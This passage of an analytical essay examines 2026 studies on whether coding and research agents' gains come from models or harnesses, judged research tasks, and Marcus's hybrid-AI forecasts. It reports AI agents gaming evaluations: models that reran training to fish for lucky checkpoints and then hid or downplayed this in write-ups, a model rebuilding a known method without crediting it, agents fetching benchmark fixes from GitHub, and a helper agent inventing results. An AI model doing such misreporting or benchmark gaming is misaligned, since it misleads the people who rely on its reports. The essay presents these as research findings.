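One reason for doubt is that nearly all software consists of conditions and loops, and programs like this surrounded language models long before coding agents worked well. In 2021, Nakano and colleagues used a harness that carried out GPT-3's browser commands. The team behind SWE-agent, an influential coding agent from 2024, at first put much of its effort into special tools and interfaces for the model. A year later, the team wrote that models had improved so much that agents no longer needed many of these. SWE-agent's smaller successor, mini-SWE-agent, scored over 74 percent with only a command line on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems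 reviewed by people.

This history suggests that the gain came from the models, but the harnesses changed over the same years, so separating their effects takes an experiment.

### Swapping the model, then the harness

Researchers can run different models in one harness, then run one model in different harnesses. On one of its leaderboards, the SWE-bench team runs every model in the same harness, mini-SWE-agent.

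*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agents, collects SWE-bench scores for various models and harnesses. In mini-SWE-agent, the score rose from 52.8 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8 percent with Claude Opus 4.5. In a version of SWE-agent with added tools, it rose from 49.0 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2 percent with Claude Opus 4. Changing the harness mattered almost as much for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the oldest of these models, which scored from 33.6 to 53.6 percent depending on the harness. Scores for Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 ranged only from 73.2 to 77.6 percent. This range may be narrower partly because the survey compares fewer harnesses for these models, but the narrowing fits the SWE-agent team's account.

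*Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, reports a spread of 16.8 percentage points among twelve models in one harness. GPT-5.5's scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses, and Claude Opus 4.7's by 7.2 points across three. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the model's share, because twelve results will usually spread more widely than three or five, and because the weakest model scored only 4.3 percent.

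Results on another benchmark, Claw-SWE-Bench, are very different. *Doc2Harness* (2026) reports that the choice of harness shifted scores there by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4. Liu and Han note that one of those harnesses scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 percent with a full one. A bad connection can therefore greatly lower a good model's score, but this result doesn't show that elaborate rules make a properly connected model more capable.

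### Repeating the same run

Most of these comparisons ran each combination of model and harness only once. Because a model picks its tokens partly at random, the same model in the same harness solves a somewhat different set of problems each time. Liu and Han therefore repeated many of their runs unchanged. They also cut off the agents' internet access because, in early trials with it, DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the real fix from GitHub, which hosts the code, in 71 percent of attempts.

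The table covers five of the seven models and shows how many of the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified each one solved. Where a cell has several numbers, each is the result of a separate run.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 23, 24 |
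| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |

Changing the model affects the score far more than changing the harness, the software around it. In the median comparison, changing the harness switched the outcome between pass and fail on 13 percent of problems, the same share as repeating a run with nothing changed. Changing the model switched the outcome on 26 percent.

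A test on only the 45 hardest problems would detect a true difference of 13 points just half the time, so Liu and Han also ran four of the models on most of the remaining problems. On average, those four scored 0.2 points higher in Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent, and an average difference of more than 2 points is unlikely given the data. Liu and Han also tested an older model, Claude Opus 5, in a year-old release of Claude Code. The number of the 45 hardest problems it solved was within one of its result in the current release. If Claude Code's rules were the main source of its ability, a year of work on them should have helped more, and Claude Opus 5.5 should have done much worse in a harness with almost no rules.

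*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compares three large harnesses with a smaller one, mini-SWE-agent, using four models on 58 chains of coding tasks. The larger harness did clearly worse in five of the twelve pairings of harness and model, and clearly better in none.

Harnesses still matter in some cases. On the larger set of problems, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, probably because OpenCode does not prompt the model to continue when a reply hits the length limit. Of the 34 attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest problems, however, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent.

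The harness often affects cost more than success rates. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per attempt in Claude Code as in OpenCode, without a detectable gain in problems solved. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports a fortyfold difference in tokens per solved task between OpenCode and another harness, Goose, while success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points. The fortyfold figure looks doubtful because it implies that Goose used only about 750 tokens per step, which is hardly enough for its instructions and the conversation so far. Goose may count tokens differently, and Vats and Golev list token accounting as a possible cause.

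### What even the smallest harness provides

These experiments compare large harnesses with small ones. They do not measure how much a model gains from having a harness at all, since even mini-SWE-agent lets the model run programs and read the results.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) offers some evidence that running tests after the last edit helps. For three models on 642 tasks, doing so roughly doubled the odds of success, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 67 percent. The comparison accounts for the harness, the programming language and the length of the run. It may still overstate the benefit, because an agent that understands a bug is probably also more likely to get as far as testing its fix.

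Liu and Han removed the command line from Claude Code, leaving Claude Opus 5 with tools for reading and editing files but presumably no way to run the tests. The number of problems it solved, out of 45, changed by at most one. This is a striking result for a model working alone or nearly alone. But the sample is small, and the problems have been public since 2024, so the model may have seen some of the fixes in training.

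Passing tests is also an incomplete measure of good programming. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, states in its *Notes* that maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' fixes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. These experiments measure how much the model and the harness each contribute to test scores, and the split could be different for code that maintainers would accept.

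### Pretraining loss

Another way to study models without their tools is to measure how well they predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, reports such measurements for the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki argues that most AI methods merely harness the intelligence that comes from training a network to predict a very large body of data.

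The measure is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token in a text, the researcher looks up the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then averages the negative logarithms:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

If a model gives the correct next tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, its loss is 0.83. A lower loss means better predictions. The perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, or 2.3, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens.

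OpenAI measured loss on code from its own projects that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the results for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times faster. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct token grew by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 17 percent a year in the second. The measurement does not involve a search engine, interpreter or checker, so none of these contributed to the gain.

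The loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, GPT-4o and the thinking model o3 had about the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

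In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. At least some of that progress came from the model rather than the software around it, because reinforcement learning changes the network itself.

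The sudden improvement in 2026 has more than one possible explanation. gw, a user of the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up, applying two years of research at once. If so, the faster pace may not last. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement, though he doubts it. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so such a change could hide an earlier improvement.

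Broader tests do not show the same jump. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish technology site Techkoll, describes a tentative explanation from METR researchers, who suggest that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens. Prediction and task performance are evidently related, but progress in one can speed up without the same happening in the other.

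Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points to a possible role for tools. It found that progress on three of its four measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. Progress on the fourth, based on WeirdML V2, continued at a steady rate. In that test, models have five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has concentrated on other settings.

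### Tool calls that contribute nothing

A system can score higher with a tool even if many of its calls to that tool are useless. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested models that can zoom in on part of a picture before answering, for example to read a small sign in a street scene. They ran each model without the zoom tool, with it, and with a faulty version that returned a random part of the picture instead of the part the model requested. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on V*, one of their five sets of questions.

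| Model | No tool | Working tool | Faulty tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 |

DeepEyes did equally well in all three conditions, so its zooming seems to have made no difference. Thyme kept two thirds of its small gain when the tool returned the wrong part of the picture. The last three models clearly used what the tool returned. When it was wrong, they often detected the error and tried again until they ran out of calls, which explains part of the large drop in their scores. They still did much worse than usual when Wang and colleagues made them answer at that point.

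The researchers also measured the effect of single calls. They took the model's probability for the correct option, subtracted its probability for the strongest wrong one, and recorded how much this lead changed after the call. For DeepEyes, the lead grew by an average of 0.41 when the model saw the part of the picture it had asked for and by 0.36 when it saw a random part, so most of the gain came from making the call and only about 0.05 from seeing the requested part. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 0.20 and practically zero, so nearly all of the gain came from seeing the requested part.

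Wang and colleagues then sorted every attempt. They classed an attempt's calls as useless if the model was almost certain of the right answer before the first call, or if none of the returned pictures helped more than trivially. Calls were useless in 73 percent of DeepEyes's attempts, 71 percent of Qwen3-VL-8B's and 35 percent of Mini-o3's. The models used the tool well in 8, 21 and 45 percent of attempts, respectively. The remaining attempts had no calls, or had useful calls followed by ones the model no longer needed. Qwen3-VL-8B's entire overall gain of 6.9 points from the tool came from the 21 percent of attempts in which it used the tool well.

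That last result comes partly from sorting the cases using the correct answers. Where a model was already almost certain to answer correctly, a tool had no room to raise its score. Zooming in to confirm an answer can also be sensible, since the model doesn't have the correct answer to check against. The random-picture test has neither problem and is more convincing, but it covers only open models with a single kind of tool, so it provides little evidence about web search or running code.

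Wang and colleagues suspect that training is the cause. If the reward depends only on the final answer, an attempt with three pointless calls gets the same reward as one with a single useful call. They have not tested this by training models with different rewards.

### Why the shares need not add up

Even perfect experiments might not divide a gain into one share for the model and one for the tools, because the split can depend on which is changed first. Suppose an old model solves 10 percent of a set of tasks without tools and 15 percent with them, while a new model solves 30 percent without tools and 70 percent with them. Changing the model and adding the tools raises the score by 60 points. If the developers add the tools first, 5 of those points come from the tools and 55 from the new model. If they change the model first, 20 come from the model and 40 from the tools.

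Both accounts are correct. The new model alone is worth 20 points and the tools alone are worth 5, which leaves 35 points that appear only when the two are together:

70 − 30 − 15 + 10 = 35.

Splitting those 35 points equally between the model and the software would be an accounting convention that doesn't describe how the system works. A better model can write a better search query or make more sense of an error message, which makes the same tool more useful.

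A harness can also become less useful as models improve. For example, a reminder to run the tests may help a weak model but add nothing for a stronger one that runs them anyway. This would explain why the choice of harness mattered so much for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and so little for its successors. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which weaker models were also more sensitive to their harness.

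Liu and Han found a case where the apparent benefit of a model's thinking depended on the harness. Turning off Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's thinking lowered its score on the 45 hardest problems by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but raised it slightly in Claude Code and OpenCode. Eleven points is only five problems, so chance may have contributed, but a researcher using a single harness would have reported either that thinking helped a lot or that it did nothing.

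Training makes the two contributions even harder to separate, because developers can train a model inside the harness it will later use. Liu and Han cite experiments by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another. Part of a model's apparent ability is therefore familiarity with particular software. Not every model depends on its usual harness this much. Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well in OpenCode as in Anthropic's own Claude Code.

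## Research tasks where no program can check the answer

A coding agent that edits the hotel's booking program can run the tests to find out whether the crash is gone. An agent doing research can test its code too, but passing tests show only that the experiment ran. Suppose the agent tests a warning system for bad data on twelve small tables it made up. The program may run without errors and calculate the right averages, but the study is still worthless if real tables look nothing like the made-up ones.

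Voting and web search also help less on these tasks. Ten copies of a model may all choose the same poor design, and a vote among them would then select it. Web search can find earlier studies but can't settle whether a new one adds anything to them. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) notes that computers can run a program, check a formal proof or repeat a calculation, but experts have to judge whether a result is new, what it explains and where an approximation stops being valid.

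### Reinventing a training method

The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could match a recent human invention (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 for a new way to train a language model after pretraining, and compared their answers with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

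Each model had 3,000 hours on GPUs, the chips that train neural networks, and no internet access. It had to generate ideas, program them, run the experiments and choose what to try next. Epoch AI measured how much the resulting method improved on a strong existing one, as a percentage of SDPO's improvement. A score of 100 percent would mean matching the human researchers.

Sol scored 35 percent on a generous reading, but its method also made training much slower. The score dropped to 15 percent when Epoch AI compared results after similar training time and excluded gains outside the task's scope. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. In the full report of the same title, Owen (2026) gives Fable 5 a score of 2 percent, practically no improvement.

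The models' write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which lets a useless method look good by luck. A method no better than the existing one has a 50 percent chance of beating the existing method's average score in a single run, but a 97 percent chance of beating it at least once in five runs. The models' written reasoning showed that they recognized the problem. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described their methods at length but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

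This task had an automatic score, but the researchers still had to check every result themselves because the score could not show whether a method was new or whether a gain was due to luck.

Epoch AI also tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which did better but had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It had searched the starting code for "SDPO" but never mentioned the method in its write-up. Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO, gave up after several bad results and presented another change as its main idea, though that change contributed little. We therefore can't tell from these scores whether either model could have invented the method. Both models still fell short of the original result, as did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper to read, so knowing the idea was not enough to match that result.

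The comparison uses only one human invention, and it favors people because researchers publish the projects that worked. Fable 5's score may also understate what the underlying model can do, since Anthropic had limited its ability to help with frontier AI development. Owen and Bye expect that a model from a year earlier would have done far worse.

### Two unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the main questions from two unpublished papers, which had no automatic score. Researchers who wrote those papers graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was built for.

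The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credit for GPUs. They did the engineering without human help, except that the researchers had to fix one bug in OpenClaw. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU setups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The graders gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1, both clear rejections.

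Both graders thought the agents had started with reasonable ideas, similar to the graders' own first attempts. The agents then abandoned those ideas on weak evidence. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agents had to hand something in, which may have encouraged a negative result, but they also had plenty of time to start again, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

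Unlike Epoch AI, the researchers found no significant attempt by the agents to inflate results. The agents dropped attractive claims when their experiments didn't support them. On five occasions, a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught it each time.

Two papers are a very small sample. If agents could write an acceptable paper on half of such questions, they would still fail on both a quarter of the time. Two failures are strong evidence only against success rates above about 78 percent, where they would happen less than one time in twenty. Before the runs, twelve collaborators estimated the chance of at least a weak acceptance, and their median guess was 30 percent. At that rate, both papers would be rejected about half the time.

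The logs are more informative than the grades because they show how the agents failed, so the researchers could check whether the same failures happened again. They repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Sol did better in that it found a real dataset, but it made no new contribution either. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying ideas, and had little left to test the one it chose. The failures were therefore not limited to one model or harness.

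The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in a particular way. The core team was also known for doubting that AI would soon automate its own development, as its members acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary for general readers. They released the reviews so others could check their judgment.

Newer models may do better. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report fast progress on the skills that AI research requires. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

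Kirgis's team also explains in its summary why a weakness in one part of research could limit the whole. If agents do half of a project a hundred times faster and the other half takes as long as before, the whole project goes only about twice as fast.

### Does AI improve fastest where checking is cheap?

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed as a general rule that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five conditions that help: people agree on what a good answer is, checking takes seconds, a computer can check many answers at once, the check closely tracks real quality, and it can rank answers as well as pass or fail them. A sudoku meets most of these conditions, but a new diet meets hardly any, because anyone can propose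 one in a sentence and finding out whether it is healthy takes years.

Results on scored research tasks fit the rule. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that a system from the startup Intology beat the human baseline on PostTrainBench, where a program scores how well an agent has trained small language models. The system needed huge amounts of computing to do so. In a contest run by the company Prime Intellect, agents tried to speed up the training of a small model. The organizers had slightly overstated how much scores vary by chance, and in 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured the variation instead of relying on their figure. These agents handled random variation much more carefully than those in Epoch AI's test.

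Wei also points out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that nearly all of them are easy to verify. This supports Wei's rule less than it seems to, because tasks that are hard to verify rarely become benchmarks. The same problem affects a METR finding that might seem to count against the rule. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the length of task models can complete has grown at broadly similar rates in nine domains, but all nine have benchmarks.

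*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) tests the link more directly, using 22 domains and 55 automated loops for improving AI systems. Domains whose outputs are harder to verify tended to have fewer loops, with a correlation of −0.67 after allowing for how capable models already were. Domains where models were more capable tended to have more loops, but after allowing for ease of checking, that correlation was 0.45 and could have been chance. The first correlation is partly built in, since an automated loop needs an automatic target. The paper also shows that models can become good at a domain without such a target. They scored between 67.8 and 80.8 in law, history, economics, philosophy and clinical decisions, which all lack one, and this was about as well as they did in domains where the loops have worked.

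Easy checking doesn't guarantee fast progress either. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compared rates of discovery before and after the start of 2026. Reports of security flaws rose sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 6 in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. AI found at least 18 of those 39. But seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms showed no clear acceleration, although a computer can score nearly all of them. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year, and its developers credited a language model in only one change. People may have spent less on AI for these problems, or companies may be keeping their improvements secret. The comparison also predates the autumn's mathematical proofs, which fit Wei's rule much better.

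A score may also be of little use to a model that doesn't learn from it. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) had models play Earthborne Rangers repeatedly and found little evidence that they learned from experience. According to Epoch AI's later update, the best models began to outplay the median person on average with the release of GPT-6 Astra, but a high average doesn't show that they improve from one game to the next. Wei's rule is about training, where a program adjusts the network after each score, so this result doesn't contradict the rule but does limit where it applies.

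### People, rubrics and models as judges

Where no program can check the work, people usually do, but they are slow and often disagree. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Those figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. Two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would disagree on 37.5 percent of the decisions, so the NeurIPS committees did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

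AI-written papers have passed human review. One of three papers from a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. But a developer can submit many papers cheaply and report only the successes, so an acceptance means little unless the developer also reports the number of attempts.

A rubric, a list of criteria that experts write in advance, can make judging more consistent. Lawyers can write one for a legal question because they know what a good answer must contain. For an open research question nobody knows this yet, so a rubric can usually name only general qualities. The form that Kirgis and colleagues used covers quality, clarity, significance and originality, and someone still has to decide what is original. Their graders could judge in detail because they had spent months on the same questions, which makes the method hard to use on questions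 that nobody has answered. (Both agents also went over the nine-page limit, which a program could have caught.)

Language models cost much less than human judges. Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent a reviewer, another copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and the review form. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewer never recommended acceptance. It found many of the same faults as the human graders, including hand-picked examples, but it listed them among minor complaints and mostly gave a "weak reject", while the human graders were harsher. One outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents relied too heavily on its recommendations. Neither final paper was good, so the experiment can't show whether the model reviewer would have accepted a good one.

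People agreed with OpenAI's grader of factual claims 75 percent of the time, and grading factual claims is simpler than judging research. If a judge of research were right 75 percent of the time, on good and bad papers alike, and one paper in twenty were good, only about one in seven of the papers it accepted would be good.

Models used as judges may improve along with the models they judge. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that documents will come with a checklist showing whether several language models found the facts accurate, the logic consistent and the main idea new. Programmers can already check their work with tests and mathematicians with Lean, and Cunningham expects other knowledge work to follow as models get better at verifying. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) partly supports this, finding that models judged answers more accurately on the kinds of task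 they solved better. Judging was relatively easy for sudoku and competition mathematics. On other tasks, such as recalling facts, judging an answer took essentially the same knowledge as producing one, so a model that couldn't answer was also a poor judge.

Research seems to fall between these cases. The reviewer in the Kirgis experiment could criticize a design that the agent couldn't repair, which suggests that models are better at judging research than at doing it. Kirgis and colleagues think that a reliable judge could speed up progress by providing rewards for training. With an unreliable judge, training would reward work that was wrongly rated as good, much as AlphaEvolve's searches exploited flawed scores. Using several models as judges, as Cunningham suggests, would help only where they make different mistakes.

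## Whether the record refutes the forecasts or confirms the call for hybrids

Forecasts are hard to grade when nobody has agreed on the criteria in advance. Marcus has graded his own several times. In *Two years later*, he called his 2022 essay on deep learning hitting a wall "right on the money", though he would have softened the title slightly to make clear that progress in some directions does not mean progress in all of them.

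### Marcus's reviews of his own forecasts

In his early 2025 review, *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, Marcus wrote that adding data and computing power to language models had not produced artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that newer models had begun to use symbolic techniques. He saw one more huge advance, GPT-4, but nothing that deserved the name GPT-5. The latest systems still hallucinated and made errors in reasoning, he wrote, and companies with similar models were competing on price because nobody had pulled far ahead. He conceded that the 2022 essay had not anticipated how well a system like Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes long reports, might work.

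Some of these points are better evidence than others. Marcus acknowledges that he did not spell out the argument about price competition until 2023 and 2024, so it can't count as a forecast from 2022. He also says that the essay never predicted exactly one more leap. He played down the new thinking models, arguing that they had improved only in certain areas, such as coding and mathematics. That argument has not held up well, because by the end of 2025 gpt-5-thinking was making fewer factual errors in biographies without a browser than o3 made with one.

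In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (July 2025), Marcus argued that tools had settled the matter. In one of his examples, ChatGPT, apparently working without code, drew a five-by-five crossword grid and listed REACT as a down answer, though the letters in that column read RCRCT. The model o3 wrote a Python program and produced a proper grid. His main evidence was a chart from the launch of xAI's Grok 4 of scores on a difficult exam called Humanity's Last Exam. Extra computing seemed to bring smaller and smaller gains without tools, and scores were much higher when the model could use them.

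The chart shows that tools helped, but it is poor evidence that the model alone was near a limit because, as Marcus notes, the units on the horizontal axis are unclear. Claude Opus 5.5 has since averaged 68 percent without tools on HLE-Diamond, a revised version of the exam. The questions are different, so that score can't extend xAI's curve, but it suggests that models without tools were not near a limit in 2025.

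*The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026), a conference paper, makes the most formal case for hybrids and offers two testable arguments. One is that a rule that holds for blocks A and B also holds for blocks X and Y, so a system that reasons logically should do equally well with either pair of names. Belle and Marcus suspect that language models do not, and infer that a separate logical solver is unavoidable. GPT-4 did have this weakness and failed nearly all the planning problems with changed names. In Corrêa and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well with random names as with ordinary ones, but GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its successes, so the weakness has not disappeared everywhere.

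Belle and Marcus also point out that a neural network may give some probability to outputs that break a rule, which is a serious concern when safety depends on the rule. Better models break rules less often, but they still do not guarantee compliance. Gemini still failed about a third of those planning problems, and a validator would have caught every invalid plan. Recent progress has not weakened this argument, but it supports checking a model's output and provides little evidence about what the model can achieve.

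### Only a first step

Marcus does not think today's hybrids are the answer. *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) set out a longer program, and in 2026 Marcus wrote that only its first part, combining networks with symbols, had been achieved. Large stores of explicit knowledge, sound reasoning and world models were still to come. A world model is an internal account of what exists and how it behaves, which a system can update as things change. For example, someone who watches a friend put keys in a drawer knows the keys are still there after the drawer closes. Marcus wants systems that build such models in symbolic form as they go, and thinks attaching an interpreter to a language model connects the two too loosely. He suspects that leaving the language model at the center may be a mistake.

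Belle and Marcus describe hybrids as probably necessary but not sufficient. This is a reasonable position, and Marcus held it before the recent successes, so he did not invent it to explain away failures. But it makes his record harder to score, because he can count a hybrid that works as a success and explain one that makes mistakes by saying that hybrids are not enough. Only the claim that hybrids are necessary could be refuted, by a system that does without symbolic parts what he said required them. Whether any such system exists depends on how broadly he defines a symbolic part.

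### The replies

Marcus describes resistance to hybrids followed by a quiet surrender, and he has some good quotations to show the resistance. In 2018, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared hybrids to putting electricity into a gas engine instead of building an electric car. Hinton said recent progress had come from "sucking in data, not from people putting programs inside".

There is less evidence that deep learning's supporters were surrendering when they adopted symbolic tools. Marcus dates OpenAI's use of such tools to 2023, when it introduced Code Interpreter, which lets ChatGPT run Python. But OpenAI researchers had connected a language model to a proof checker in 2020, and to a calculator and a web browser in 2021. Ilya Sutskever co-wrote the 2020 paper, and Marcus's essay, quoting the journalist Karen Hao, presents him as a staunch champion of deep learning. A user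 called ACCount36 made the same objection in the Hacker News thread *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, arguing that if giving a model Python proves Marcus right, the big AI companies have been winning by his standard since 2022.

Both accounts can be partly right, because Hinton did not run these projects. Some of the most famous people in the field dismissed hybrids while engineers at deep learning laboratories built systems that fit the broad definition of a hybrid. Hinton's advice, taken literally, would have ruled out useful work. Marcus has also denied on X that he regards the laboratories' use of harnesses as a failure.

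Another reply is that the network works out how to solve the problem. When a model solves the Tower of Hanoi with Python, no engineer has supplied a rule for moving disks. The model chooses to write a program, writes it and reads the output. Marcus says that Code Interpreter is "literally" what Hinton warned against, and people did attach the interpreter. But a network trained on data wrote the program that solves the puzzle, and that is close to what Hinton recommended.

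The computer scientist Richard Sutton gave the best-known version of this view in a short 2019 essay, "The bitter lesson". According to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, Sutton argued that researchers had repeatedly tried to build human insights into machines since the 1950s, and that methods which relied on computing power for "search and learning" had repeatedly beaten those attempts. In 2025, Sutton said that the lesson still applied and that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

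The words "manually crafted" matter because search is itself a classical technique, and Sutton recommends it. A harness that tries thousands of programs and keeps the best therefore does not violate his lesson, and neither does a program that the model writes for itself. The lesson applies better to the hundreds of hand-written branches that Marcus admired in Claude Code's source. Liu and Han's comparison supports Sutton there, since the models did about as well in a harness with almost no rules. Lean's kernel is a harder case for him, because it is purely symbolic and written by hand, yet it becomes more valuable as models write longer proofs. But it contains no guidance on how to prove anything, so Sutton could say that it leaves the insight to the model. Scientific American offers Stockfish, the strongest chess program, as another counterexample because it combines a neural network with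 a tree of legal moves, but that tree is also a form of search, which Sutton recommends.

The last reply concerns Marcus's claim that deep learning was hitting a wall. *Why Deep Learning Hasn’t Hit a Wall* (Lovely, 2026) notes that he made it a year before GPT-4 came out, and that headlines announced another wall in late 2024. Marcus has answered that critics misremember his essay, and wrote on X that it was never about AI's upper limits. The essay argued that scaling language models would not be enough for AGI and that developers would have to add symbolic tools. In a reply to the forecaster Peter Wildeford, Marcus wrote that neurosymbolic AI "is saving deep learning from hitting the wall".

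That defense would work if the forecast had been conditional. Someone who says a shop will close unless it finds a new supplier isn't wrong if it finds one and stays open. The body of the 2022 essay can be read this way, though its title can't. Even on that reading, the condition fits only part of what happened. Google's system needed Lean to approach a gold medal at the 2024 mathematical olympiad, but a year later models from Google and OpenAI earned gold in ordinary language, without an interpreter or proof checker. Text prediction, which scaling was supposed to have stopped improving, improved about seven times faster after February 2026 than in the previous four years, again without either tool.

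Marcus's narrower claim, that developers needed more than bigger models and more text, has held up better. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and most of the progress in those years came from new kinds of training. People who believed in 2022 that scale was enough were therefore wrong about that period. In *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, Marcus recalls that the slogan he was arguing against was sold on T-shirts.

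### Three meanings of "hybrid"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "hybrid", which people use for at least three kinds of system.

The loosest kind of hybrid is a model that calls ordinary programs. The model decides when to run Python or search the web, and the harness carries out its requests. François Chollet, an AI researcher whom Marcus quotes, wrote that combining a language model with a code interpreter is "obviously" neurosymbolic and that this definition is universally accepted. It is not quite universal, since Belle and Marcus leave open in a footnote whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a SAT solver. A SAT solver is a program that takes a set of logical conditions and finds a combination of true and false values that satisfies them all, or shows that none exists. It has its own method of reasoning, while an interpreter only follows the instructions that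 the model has written.

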